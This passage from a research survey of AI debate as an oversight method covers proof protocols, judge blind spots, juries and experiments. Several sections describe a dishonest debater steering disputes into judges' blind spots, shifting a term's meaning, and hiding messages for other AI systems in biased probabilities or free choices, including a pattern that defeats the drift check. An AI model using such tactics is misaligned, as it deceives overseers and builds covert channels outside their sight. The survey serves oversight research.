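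If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, so the sample will probably include a wrong one. If ε is 1%, a sample of 459 answers has a 99% chance of including an error, however long the list is. The cryptographic proof protects only against liars with limited computing power. The paper also gives less efficient versions that work even if the liar's computing power is unlimited.

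Li and colleagues show that this kind of robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity in which every answer has the same weight. Unequal weights can help a judge find an error in fewer attempts. In the three-level tree of 99 papers, with 66 in favour at every split, a false verdict requires at least 17³ = 4,913 wrong answers, about 0.5% of the total. A judge who samples evenly may need about 198 attempts on average to find a wrong answer, while a judge who uses the dual weights needs at most about 59. The drug example isn't robust at all in the equal-weight sense, because one error about the original trial changes the result, but its ρ is only 2.5.

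Neither approach fully replaces the other. The single-prover version requires a computation that everyone has fixed in advance, and Alice has to produce all 970,299 answers. In the debate, she builds the tree as she goes and expands only the branch Bob picks.

Without robustness, one AI system isn't enough. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved this for the random oracle model (ROM), in which every oracle answer is random, in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*. For any reasonable time limit t, a judge with a single untrusted prover cannot check some t-step computations without asking a number of questions proportional to t. This holds even if the judge and prover can exchange many messages, and if the judge only needs protection against dishonest provers with limited computing power.

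The result relies on the fact that a change in a few randomly placed oracle answers is hard to notice. A dishonest prover can act as if those answers were different, and a judge who asks too few questions will probably never look at them.

Alice can use the encoding behind the PCP theorem to rewrite a fragile deduction in a robust form if it is an ordinary computation, which makes a purely mathematical chain easy to spot-check. She cannot in general do the same for a chain of human judgements because, as Barbara and colleagues recount, no such encoding exists for every computation that consults a random oracle.

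### When the judge can play Bob

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, show that some debates are really single-prover proofs. Their main subject is confidentiality, for example whether an employer can check an AI system's verdict on an employee's fitness for work without seeing the medical records. In the course of proving that debate cannot guarantee this in general, they replace the second debater with a copy that the judge runs. Alice then argues with the judge alone, and the guarantees carry over. The replacement works under four conditions:

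- The honest Bob is efficient enough for the judge to run.
- Bob starts with the same information as the judge. Both know the question and can query the oracle, and neither has Alice's private evidence.
- An honest Alice with a true claim wins against every opponent, which includes the judge's copy of Bob.
- A single honest strategy for Bob defeats every dishonest Alice.

The judge takes over Bob's role and his work. If the judge asked v questions before and Bob asked b, the judge now asks v + b, and the running times add in the same way. For a chain of 1,024 human judgements, the doubly-efficient protocol with fixed answers lets the judge ask one question while Bob predicts the other answers. After the replacement, the judge has to ask for those answers too, about 1,025 questions in total. In this case, debate's advantage over a single prover is that it moves the work from people to an AI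 system.

For the hard t-step computations that Barbara and colleagues construct, Bob and the judge must together ask a number of oracle questions proportional to t in any debate that meets the four conditions. If they asked fewer, replacing Bob would produce a single-prover proof that the impossibility result rules out. This confirms the result for deductive chains without assuming a fixed tree.

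The original debates with unlimited computing power fail the first condition. Prover-estimator debate fails the last, because Bob's best strategy depends on how Alice lies. Li and colleagues' protocol meets all four conditions whenever the dual program is easy to solve, and an honest Bob asks no oracle questions in it. A short program could calculate the weights and pick the subclaims without requiring any more human answers.

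For stable arguments, then, the judge doesn't have to trust that training has produced an honest opponent as capable as Alice. The need for that trust was the main objection to debate in *How to Avoid Debate*. A trained Bob could still be useful, because the program has a guaranteed chance of only 1 in 64 of finding the mistake in the three-level example, while an AI system with a good idea of where the mistake is might find it on the first attempt.

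Chiesa and colleagues offer another method that needs only one AI system and also works for fragile computations. Each answer from the oracle comes with a digital signature, so anyone can confirm it is genuine without repeating the query. Alice collects the signed answers and gives a short cryptographic proof that they lead to her result. The judge needs to query the oracle only once, to get the key for checking signatures.

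This suits a database or a laboratory instrument, where trusted hardware can easily sign thousands of results. When the answers are human judgements, a person must make and sign each one. Alice can no longer substitute her own predictions, so a chain that calls for 1,024 judgements requires 1,024 human answers before the judge begins.

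## Steps that cannot be judged on their own

All of these protocols rely on a judge who rules on one small step without reading the rest of the argument. This is safe only if the step allows local checking, meaning the judge can reach the right ruling from the step and its stated inputs, and nothing else in the chain would change that ruling. For example, a judge can refute the claim that 699 is prime by dividing by 3, without knowing why the number came up. Byrnes's email to the bolt supplier doesn't allow local checking, because the right ruling depends on more than the email and its stated inputs.

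In the theory, each step can be checked locally by definition. In the doubly-efficient model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, each entry t in the transcript has a set of relevant entries, I(t), which the agreed instructions read to produce it. An ordinary computing step reads a constant number of bits, while a human judgement may need up to l bits, the length of one question to the human-judgement oracle. The oracle's answer depends only on those l bits. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly define the right answer to each bottom-level question as the oracle's verdict on a specified part of the full proof. Arguments in ordinary language have no such guarantee, so researchers have to find out by experiment how often the steps in those arguments can be checked locally.

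### Film reviews judged one step at a time

Ought (2020) ran an experiment of this kind as part of its work on factored cognition, research into whether people who each see only a small part of a problem can solve it together. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

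Each judge saw either one subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated from that evidence how likely the claim was to be true. The judges never saw the review. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, and judging the steps worked somewhat better. With the most favourable settings, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and the settings gave nearly all the weight to the most sceptical judge of each step. With a more moderate setting, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and most steps had an average rating above 50%, even when the expert believed the claim was false.

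The arguments averaged only about four steps. Ought also couldn't tell whether splitting a claim into subclaims worked better than quoting evidence for it. The second expert could only quote the review, not explain an objection, so a real debate might do better. The individual mistakes are still informative, because many show a step that looked fine on its own but was flawed.

### A term that changes its meaning

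Alice can win by using an ambiguous term and changing its meaning depending on which part of her argument Bob attacks. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says there are three up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10".

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Does the range contain two primes? | Do the two counts add up to the total? |
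|---|---|---|
| includes 5 | yes, 5 and 7 | no, because 5 counts twice |
| excludes 5 | no, only 7 | yes |

Neither meaning supports the whole argument. But if Bob disputes the count, Alice can choose the meaning that includes 5, and if he disputes the addition, she can choose the one that excludes it. Either way, a judge who looks only at the disputed step will find it correct. In general, Alice argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X is true only under one reading and implies Y only under the other.

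Bob can ask what "between" means, but some terms would take more text to define than the judge can read. In the physics debates, "the displacement due to the iceberg" was ambiguous even apart from whether the iceberg included the air. It could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water that the iceberg's weight displaces, and "weight" also had two meanings. The judge couldn't just penalise vague statements, because each argument was limited to 250 characters and honest debaters were vague too.

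The remedy is cross-examination, in which Bob questions a copy of Alice that doesn't know which part he will attack. He disputes the count if the copy says that the range excludes 5, and the addition if it says that the range includes 5. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues used, he could ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, so he could also expose copies that contradicted each other. The questioning took none of the judge's time.

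This has several limits:

- **Evasion.** A copy may reply that the question is badly framed. Bob can quote that reply if Alice later relies on the claim, but Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.
- **Very ambiguous terms.** They worked through cases that a single question could settle, and described their argument for harder cases as "hand-wavy".
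- **Human debaters.** Nobody can copy a person as they were ten minutes ago. One substitute is to let debaters go back and replay the debate when an answer surprises them, which requires good faith. Another is to question a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tested the teammate version, and a reader pointed out that a losing team could call for such a test just to gamble on the result.

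The formal model excludes ambiguity by treating each question as an exact string of bits that always has the same answer or the same probability of a "yes". In ordinary language, ambiguity remains even if Alice writes out her whole argument in advance, as in pointing, because she can still change what she means by her words.

### True claims that mislead

An argument can also mislead when every claim in it is true and every term is clear. In one of Ought's cases, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims, slightly shortened, were:

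1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The subclaims seem to support the main claim, but none of them establishes that the politics was the reason for the reviewer's excitement, which was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out with a quotation because no passage in the review describes what is missing from someone else's argument. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed.

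Barnes and colleagues found a similar tactic in debates about physics. A dishonest debater would often break a problem down in the wrong way and then make true claims that pointed to the wrong answer within that framework. An honest debater who only attacked this argument tended to do badly, so the researchers had both sides present their own arguments at the same time.

Barnes and Christiano also needed a way for debaters to attack the link between the subclaims and the answer. If Bob has to dispute one of four true subclaims, he loses whichever he picks. They added another question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. They call a dispute over this question a meta-debate. It lets Bob accept all four subclaims about the film and challenge the inference from them, by arguing that they don't show why the reviewer was excited.

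However, this step takes every claim in the round as input, so it is usually harder to judge than the claims themselves. Bob also has to explain why the inference fails. In a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes, Beth Barnes, who was playing both sides, knew that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from each pipe, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say where the argument failed. It could still offer the perpetual motion argument, but the judge would then have to weigh two whole arguments against each other, which narrowing the dispute is meant to avoid.

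Prover-estimator debate assumes that this difficulty doesn't arise. It defines a decomposition tree so that the agreed aggregator, given correct answers to the subclaims, returns the correct answer to the claim. This is easy to arrange when the claim is that 1,024 steps are correct and the two subclaims cover the first and second halves. For the film review, an aggregator that only checked whether all four subclaims were true would return the wrong answer. A suitable aggregator would have to notice that the subclaims don't support the claim, which the judges failed to do.

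In the doubly-efficient protocols, Bob can challenge a bad inference in Alice's justification of her plan, but the judge still has to recognise that the inference is bad.

### Inputs too long to read

Sometimes a judge misreads a step because the information that would correct the mistake is somewhere else. In another of Ought's cases, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but meant immature people in their twenties. Elsewhere, the review mentioned that one of them had graduated from college.

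Many of the false claims had this structure. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The quotation makes the claim look likely, but the rest of the review shows that the claim is almost certainly false. Opponents could quote only 200 characters in reply. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant details were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

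Missing context can also make a judge reject a true claim. One film review described how a character called Ruth puts up with a racist at work, a driver whose vehicle belches black smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book, until she snaps. No single sentence is much evidence of the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Indirect or ambiguous evidence of this kind contributed to six of the 12 wrong rejections.

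The review is only a page long, so giving the judge all of it would solve these cases. For the design of an aeroplane or a large program, the inputs to one step may be too long to read. Alice could summarise them and let Bob dispute the summary, but a short summary is likely to be ambiguous. A judge may also need concepts that take months to learn, and reading the definitions may not be enough to understand them.

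Another approach is to keep splitting the inputs. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes Paul Christiano's account of a game about the contents of a picture that the judge can't see. One debater might say it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. To defend this, the debater says two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, then makes simpler and simpler claims. If the debaters end up disagreeing about one pixel, the judge looks at that pixel. Christiano played three rounds and thought the honest debater could win quite easily.

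A judge can sometimes settle a question about a large input by reading almost none of it. A picture is an especially easy case, because every pixel has a definite value and most people know roughly what a cat looks like. Three informal rounds are also very little evidence.

Saunders describes an extreme version of this approach for iterated amplification, in which copies of a person answer the subquestions. Each copy may see only a tiny input, which reduces the risk that a manipulative message will corrupt it. The proposed limits range from 10⁸ possible inputs, which Christiano thought probably safe, to 10³⁰, which he thought probably unsafe. Saunders converts this range to roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. A copy can pass longer material to another copy without reading it.

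The formal model allows long inputs. In the doubly-efficient protocol that uses pointing, the judge's time of O(l log T) grows with the length of the question, l. Suppose a transcript has 2²⁰ bits (about a million) and judging one step requires half of them. Ignoring constants, the judge then needs 2¹⁹ × 20, or about 10 million, operations, mostly to look up each bit by its address. Reading the whole transcript from start to finish would take less time, so the protocol no longer saves the judge any work, although the theorem still holds.

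The model assumes that everyone knows which inputs matter at each step, because the agreed instructions identify them. In an ordinary argument, Alice chooses what to quote, so Bob needs enough room to show what she left out.

### Knowing without an argument

Local checking also requires a step to check. People know many things from experience without being able to explain how. While choosing questions for the physics debates, Barnes and colleagues considered one about the surprising behaviour of a slinky, a long, loose toy spring. Videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could easily find a convincing explanation. They dropped the question because they didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only reason is that experiments come out that way.

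Translation is a harder case. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano credits the example to Wei Dai, who took part in online discussions of his proposals. A person who has seen many English phrases with their French translations may learn to translate without being able to explain how. They can use the skill only by translating a whole sentence. If we divide the sentence among people who each see a few words, the translation gets worse. If we keep dividing, we end up with people who don't know French and can only suggest looking things up in a dictionary.

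Christiano proposes breaking tasks down anyway and accepting the loss of some abilities. The group can still treat a translator as an outside source and reason about when to trust it. A debate could similarly use an AI system's track record to argue that its answer should be trusted. If the system has translated 950 of 1,000 similar sentences correctly, a judge who knows no French can understand why its next translation is probably good.

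The system's track record gives a layperson a short argument, but it is evidence about the system in general and doesn't help the judge decide whether this particular sentence is one of the 5% that the system gets wrong. The record also covers only cases that somebody could check, so a system that is reliable only on those cases would have the same record as one that is reliable everywhere. Supervisors most need help with the cases nobody can check.

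The theory excludes this difficulty by requiring a transcript that people could have checked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a "key requirement, and limitation" and leave open what to do about computations that have no such transcript of feasible length. The model also requires less justification from people than from AI systems. A person can call a study flawed from years of experience, and the oracle returns that verdict without any reasons. An AI system has to give an argument even if its intuition is better.

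### Can all good reasoning be split?

Debate could supervise everything an AI system knows only if the universality assumption is true, meaning that any good reasoning can be broken into steps that a person can judge. The steps don't have to match the system's own reasoning. Barnes and Christiano find a weaker version plausible, which they call the factored cognition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a substantial share of what a model knows has a supporting argument, perhaps very long, that people could understand one step at a time.

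Christiano tries to define universality precisely in *Towards formalizing universality*. The idea is that a debate should be at least as well informed as the AI system it supervises. Let E₁ be the estimates that come out of the debate, E₂ the beliefs that we would attribute to the AI system, and E our own expectations. The debate dominates the system if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates,

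E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

Suppose we learn that the debate gives a 70% chance of rain and the system gives 40%. If the debate dominates the system, we should put the chance of rain at 70%, because the debate's estimate already reflects the information behind the system's. Debate is universal if it dominates every computation when given only slightly more resources than that computation. Christiano calls this definition preliminary, and it depends on whose expectations we use for E, so a debate could be universal from one person's point of view and not from another's.

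Christiano's case for optimism starts from AI systems whose methods we can follow. Suppose a system predicts the behaviour of poker players by making deductions from a few rules, one of which is that a certain player's eyes tend to twitch when he lies. Debaters can repeat the deductions and check that the rules explain the past data. That gives the judge a reason to believe the rules and therefore the new predictions. If the system simulates a room atom by atom, the debaters also have to work out which atoms correspond to which people. Christiano hopes this won't be much harder than finding the simulation in the first place.

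Christiano then considers a system that reasons in a way no person would. It forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers, one of which is the forecast, so that the table satisfies certain constraints and maximises a mathematical quantity. An argument for why this works might be much longer than the method and much harder to find. Christiano doesn't expect every good method to have a "clean understandable argument" in its favour. He thinks a sufficiently careful reasoner could still learn to trust the table from its success, by finding an interpretation of the entries that explains both the constraints and the accurate forecasts. He describes this part as speculative, and says he worries most about computations that work for no reason anyone can see.

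Alex Zhu makes this point in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. HCH is an idealised version of iterated amplification, in which a person can delegate questions to copies of themselves, who can delegate in turn. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced thousands of results through intuition he couldn't explain. In one puzzle, the houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500, and the task is to find a house where the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on), and his solution covered the whole class of such problems. Zhu accepts that explicit steps can verify Ramanujan's results but doubts that they could reproduce the intuition behind them.

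In a debate, it is often enough that an answer can be checked, so Alice doesn't have to explain how she found it. The answer to the puzzle is house 204 on a street of 288, and anyone can check that the house numbers on each side of it add up to 20,706. A result that Ramanujan was right to believe but nobody had yet proved is harder to debate. Mathematicians have since proved nearly all his claims, but work on some of them continued long after his death. Until a proof existed, an honest debater could have offered little except Ramanujan's record of being right.

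A commenter on Zhu's post suggested that HCH might have to reverse-engineer such a system to find out why it works. This could take far more computation than running the system, perhaps more than any polynomial in its running time. Christiano's definition allows only a modest increase. If the commenter is right, suitable arguments might exist for everything the system knows but take too much computation to find.

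The limit on what each person may read makes the assumption stronger. If there are only 100 million possible inputs, we could record a person's response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. Saunders points out that anyone who doubts that repeated use of such a table could solve a problem should also doubt that people under this limit could. People who see more of a problem can use knowledge they can't put into words, but are also more exposed to manipulation.

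The experiments so far give little evidence about which side is right. Ought hoped to show that accuracy improves with deeper trees, and eventually to judge claims about whole collections of books, but its experiment went no further than two levels and a one-page text. The failures it found were also partly practical, since better training for the experts and room for written objections might have prevented some of them.

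Debate can be useful without full universality. Another commenter on Zhu's post proposed a weaker requirement: overseers set a budget and treat anything they can't understand within it as a problem. In debate, the judge would reject any answer that Alice can't defend in steps the judge can follow. The judge would have no reason to approve a system's unexplained intuitions, but would also reject a good translation, or a true theorem that nobody had proved yet. Developers who refused to use such answers could fall behind competitors who trusted them.

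## When the judge is wrong or misled about the last step

The judge can get a step wrong even when it is short, clear and complete. Most of the theory rules this out by defining the right answer as whatever the human-judgement oracle returns. To study a mistaken judge, theorists need a right answer that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion.

Some mistakes are random, as when a tired judge misreads a number that the next judge would read correctly. The protocol for noisy judgements reduces the effect of these mistakes by putting one step to many people and averaging their rulings. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of ruling correctly on a step, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

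Other mistakes are systematic, meaning that most people make the same one. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, but the usual quick checks don't show that it has factors, because it is odd, doesn't end in 5, and has digits that add up to 10. If each person has a 40% chance of noticing that 91 isn't prime, a majority of 101 people is right about 2% of the time, and asking more people makes the wrong verdict more likely.

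### Steering the dispute into a blind spot

In the prime-counting dispute, Alice wrongly counted 699 as a prime, and the judge caught the error by dividing by 3. If the judge instead decided by eye whether a number is prime, Alice would do better to falsely count 91, since it looks prime. Bob would still narrow the dispute to the right step, but the judge would side with Alice. Bob could still win by pointing out that 91 is 7 × 13, but only if the rules let him add evidence and the judge recognises it as decisive.

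Suppose a judge reliably misjudges 1% of all possible steps, accepting the false ones and rejecting the true ones. The debaters choose which steps to dispute, so more than 1% of verdicts could be wrong. A training signal could probably tolerate the 1% error rate that would result if disputed steps were a random sample.

If Alice is lying, she needs the judge to accept her false step. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of false steps. If Alice can think of 100 arguments for her claim, each with one false step in a random place, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fool the judge. With 459 arguments, the chance is 99%.

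A lying Bob has an easier job, because he only needs one true step that the judge will reject. A correct chain of 1,024 steps contains about ten such steps on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 29,500. An honest Alice can protect herself only by writing a chain without them, so she has to know which true steps the judge will reject.

All of this can happen even if no debater sets out to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in AI agents that do safety research. Even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

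When developers know about a judge's blind spot, they can write a rule for it. The judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* was a language model whose instructions warned that Alice might cite results that don't exist. It had to rule against any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it. Under this rule, the judge also rejects correct solutions that cite real advanced theorems without proof, and the rule doesn't help with blind spots nobody has discovered.

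### Letting Bob overturn some answers

Irving (2025) proposes a partial remedy for undiscovered errors in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Let N be a set of instructions that consults people, and H the answers they give. N would be safe if H contained no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but real people make too many mistakes. The aim is to replace N, or the debate protocol, with something that is safe under a weaker assumption:

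H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ.

Nobody needs to know which questions these are, because Bob chooses them before the debate. His set can make up at most ε of μ. Whenever the debate puts one of those questions to a person, Bob may replace the answer with any other. Irving writes that if debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

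Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, with one human judgement per paper. If μ is uniform over the 99 questions and ε is 5%, Bob can overturn up to four answers. If 66 papers support the assumption, he would have to overturn 17, so Alice wins. Overturning one answer is enough to defeat her claim if only 50 papers support the assumption, or if the claim requires all 99 judgements to go her way.

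Sensitive arguments therefore fail here too, but for a different reason. Li and colleagues need low sensitivity so that Bob can catch Alice's errors, while Irving needs robustness to protect the verdict from the human judge's errors.

Bob's set may cover far more questions than he could ever list, so Irving represents it with a saved copy of Bob, named Cliff:

1. After the debaters learn the question, the developers save a copy of Bob as he is at that moment.
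2. They draw sample questions from μ and ask Cliff which answers he would reject, to check that he stays within the limit.
3. Alice and Bob debate. When they reach a question for a person, Cliff says whether Bob may overturn the answer. The developers reset Cliff to his saved state each time.

The check in the second step requires no human judgement. In a sample of 10,000 questions, a Cliff that rejects 1% of answers will reject about 100, and one that rejects 2% will reject about 200. The resets stop Bob from changing his set to suit the way the debate is going, much as separate copies stop Alice from changing what she means in cross-examination.

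The difficulty is that Cliff has to work out in advance which answers Bob will want to overturn, anywhere in a very large argument. Irving considers building up this set of answers as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how, because questions in different branches may overlap. It is also unclear how much of the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob could then choose only sets that have an efficient description, so the protocol would guard only against errors that can be described that way.

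### One per cent of which questions?

The assumption about ε means little until someone specifies μ. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the questions trained debaters end up asking them. People might be wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, but the debaters might steer every dispute into that 1%.

Developers can avoid this gap by running debates and measuring how often people err on the questions the debaters raise. But it is then harder to believe that people are right 99% of the time, because training has rewarded the debaters for finding questions that people get wrong.

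Wei Dai raised the opposite problem in a comment on the post. Suppose the oracle can tell whether any program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. If μ covers all programs evenly, only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on this program. Bob can overturn all of them, so Alice wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. The same would happen in the caffeine research review. Questions about caffeine studies make up far less than 1% of the questions people normally face, so Bob could throw out every human judgement in the review. A useful μ has to be narrow enough to prevent this, but people still have to be reliable on it.

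Wei Dai also asked how an experiment could determine ε, since many important questions have no answer key. Irving suggested comparing ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams given more time, where such teams are more accurate. The other option was to raise ε until the AI system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing". This method sets ε by how much protection developers can add without stopping progress, which may be less than people's real error rate requires.

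Little research helps with the choice. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe the cognitive and social properties of the judgements used in AI training as "strikingly under-examined", and list biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is a known source of systematic error. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues present it as a challenge for scalable oversight.

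### Juries

In judge hacking, an AI system learns to exploit the judge's biases. Voudouris, Witte and Akata examine this in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Carro, Mester and colleagues report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk.

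The idea draws on jury theorems, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, show that many people together tend to decide well "in suitable circumstances". The example of 101 people shows how much the circumstances matter, since a jury can help with a systematic error only if most of its members don't share it.

Suppose each juror reliably misjudges 1% of steps, and the jury decides by majority vote. If the jurors' blind spots are independent, a liar has to find a step that fools most of them.

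| Jury | Steps it misjudges | Chance that a correct 1,024-step chain contains one | False arguments Alice needs for a 99% chance of fooling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One juror | 1% | 99.997% | 459 |
| Three, independent blind spots | 0.03% | 26% | about 15,500 |
| Five, independent blind spots | 0.001% | 1% | about 467,000 |
| Any number, identical blind spots | 1% | 99.997% | 459 |

Real juries fall between the last two rows. People who share a language and an education will share some misconceptions, and copies of one AI model will share nearly all of theirs. Carro and colleagues cite a prediction by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that larger panels won't help when the jurors have the same bias, and saw this in their own panels of identical models, where majority voting preserved the majority's mistake.

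Even in the third row, the judge isn't safe from a debater that can search millions of arguments. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial for a jury to be reliable in the worst case, on any claim a hostile debater could steer towards. The experiments by Carro and colleagues don't test this, because their debaters defended assigned statements and couldn't search for a weak spot. Open questions about jury design include whether jurors should discuss a step before voting, how much weight to give a confident vote, and whether to mix people with AI systems.

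### A correct verdict that carries a message

The judge can also rule correctly but pick up information that Alice chose to slip in. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe and Alice proves it, but she selects evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody asked about the cause, and the rules give Bob no reason to object.

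They describe Alice's total payoff as Φ + λΨ, where Φ measures how well she does in the debate, Ψ measures how well she achieves the hidden goal, and λ is the weight she gives to Ψ. When many strategies win the debate, she can choose among them to increase Ψ.

Their theorems concern the protocol for noisy judgements. In this protocol, Alice states a probability for each entry, and a coin toss weighted by that probability decides the entry unless Bob stops the debate. Let Q be a hidden fact coded as +1 or −1, such as whether neglected maintenance caused the damage. At every step, Alice estimates the probability honestly and adds ΔQ, where Δ is a small bias, so all her numbers are slightly too high if Q is +1 and slightly too low if it is −1.

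The allowed bias depends on d, the number that sets the judge's tolerance, which is at least 150. If Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest Bob almost never stops the debate, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the chance that an honest run would output "yes". Meanwhile, the information about Q in the transcript is at least proportional to

h × min(1, Δ²T),

where T is the number of steps and h measures how uncertain Q was at the start. A much larger bias costs Alice the debate, because Bob stops it once her number differs from his by 1/(2d).

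With d at 150, the theorem allows her to shift each probability by just under 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Suppose every step has a true probability of 50%. Someone who counts the "yes" entries can then guess Q correctly about 51% of the time after 1,024 steps, 80% after a million, and 98% after 5.76 million. So the leak matters only in very long debates with many uncertain steps. Steps that are nearly certain to come out one way add little to the leak, and the theorem assumes there are no such steps.

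Loosening the judge's tolerance makes the leak worse. Reducing d from 150 to 15 requires fewer human answers, but it also lets Alice use ten times as much bias, so she needs only 57,600 steps to reach the same 98%.

If Bob does stop the debate, the judge sees Alice's exact number for that step, which can reveal Q all at once. Suppose her bias is 0.0004 and she estimates probabilities from 1,000 samples, so her honest estimates are multiples of 0.001. A report of 0.7504 then means Q is +1, and 0.7496 means it is −1. Rounding her reports would hide the bias. Holland and colleagues suggest changing the precision of the reports, but note that this change needs its own analysis.

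The theorem measures how much information the transcript contains, whether or not the judge notices it. A slight excess of "yes" entries among millions would not sway a person, but another AI system that reads the stored transcript could decode the information. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a possible secret channel between AI systems than of a way to manipulate human judges.

### Checking for drift

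To catch a bias too small to see in any one step, Holland and colleagues let Bob also challenge Alice by claiming that her numbers have leaned in the same direction over the last W steps. The judge then asks people about all W steps, adds up the differences between their answers and Alice's numbers, and rules against her if the total is at least √W/(4d) in either direction. Random errors partly cancel in the sum, while a constant bias keeps adding up.

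The check detects a constant bias of 1/(d√W) or more. An Alice who uses such a bias wins at most 1 debate in 150, while an unbiased Alice with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time. To detect a bias half as large, Bob needs a window four times as long.

The debaters do no extra sampling per step, but the judge has to give far more answers. To catch a bias of 1/2,400 when d is 150, the window has to cover W = 256 steps. The printed formula requires 192 × d² × log(100W) answers about each step, or about 11.2 billion in total if every step needs human judgement. That is 564 times as many as the ordinary challenge requires. Tighter constants would reduce both totals, but checking a whole window would still take many more answers than checking one step.

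Alice can also avoid the check by changing her code. If Q is +1, she raises her numbers on odd steps and lowers them on even steps, and if Q is −1, she does the reverse. Over any even number of steps, the biases cancel, so Bob finds no drift. A reader who knows the pattern still learns just as much. Holland and colleagues therefore present the check as a limit on the strategy they studied, not as a guarantee that transcripts are free of hidden messages.

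### Free choices in a correct answer

Alice doesn't need to misreport anything if the question has several correct answers. In another example from Holland and colleagues, the task is to find any marked entry in a long list. Suppose there are 400 marked entries, and a hidden fact determines whether 300 of them are in the first half or the second. If Alice searches at random, she will return an entry from the half with more marked entries three times out of four, so her answer reveals something about the hidden fact even if she doesn't intend it to. If she wants to reveal it, she can deliberately favour one half. Bob has nothing to dispute, because every entry she returns is correct.

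Pfau and Irving address the deliberate version of this problem in *Unexploitable search* (2025), part of the *UK AISI Alignment Team* series on debate. They discuss how to block "malicious use of free parameters", the choices a task leaves open. A pull request has many of these, since programmers can usually write the same correct function in dozens of ways. Alice could pick the version she could most easily exploit later, or use the order of the functions to leave a message for another AI system.

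When each step has only one correct result, Alice has no such freedom in the transcript, but she can still choose which plan or product to defend. Bob could object to her choice if the question asked for the best answer instead of any correct one. The judge would then have to compare her answer with the alternatives, which is usually harder than checking that it works.

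## What experiments show about finding and judging the disputed step

The earliest debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, used images of handwritten digits, with a small image-recognition program as the judge. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them, so the judge could hardly misread the evidence. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels.

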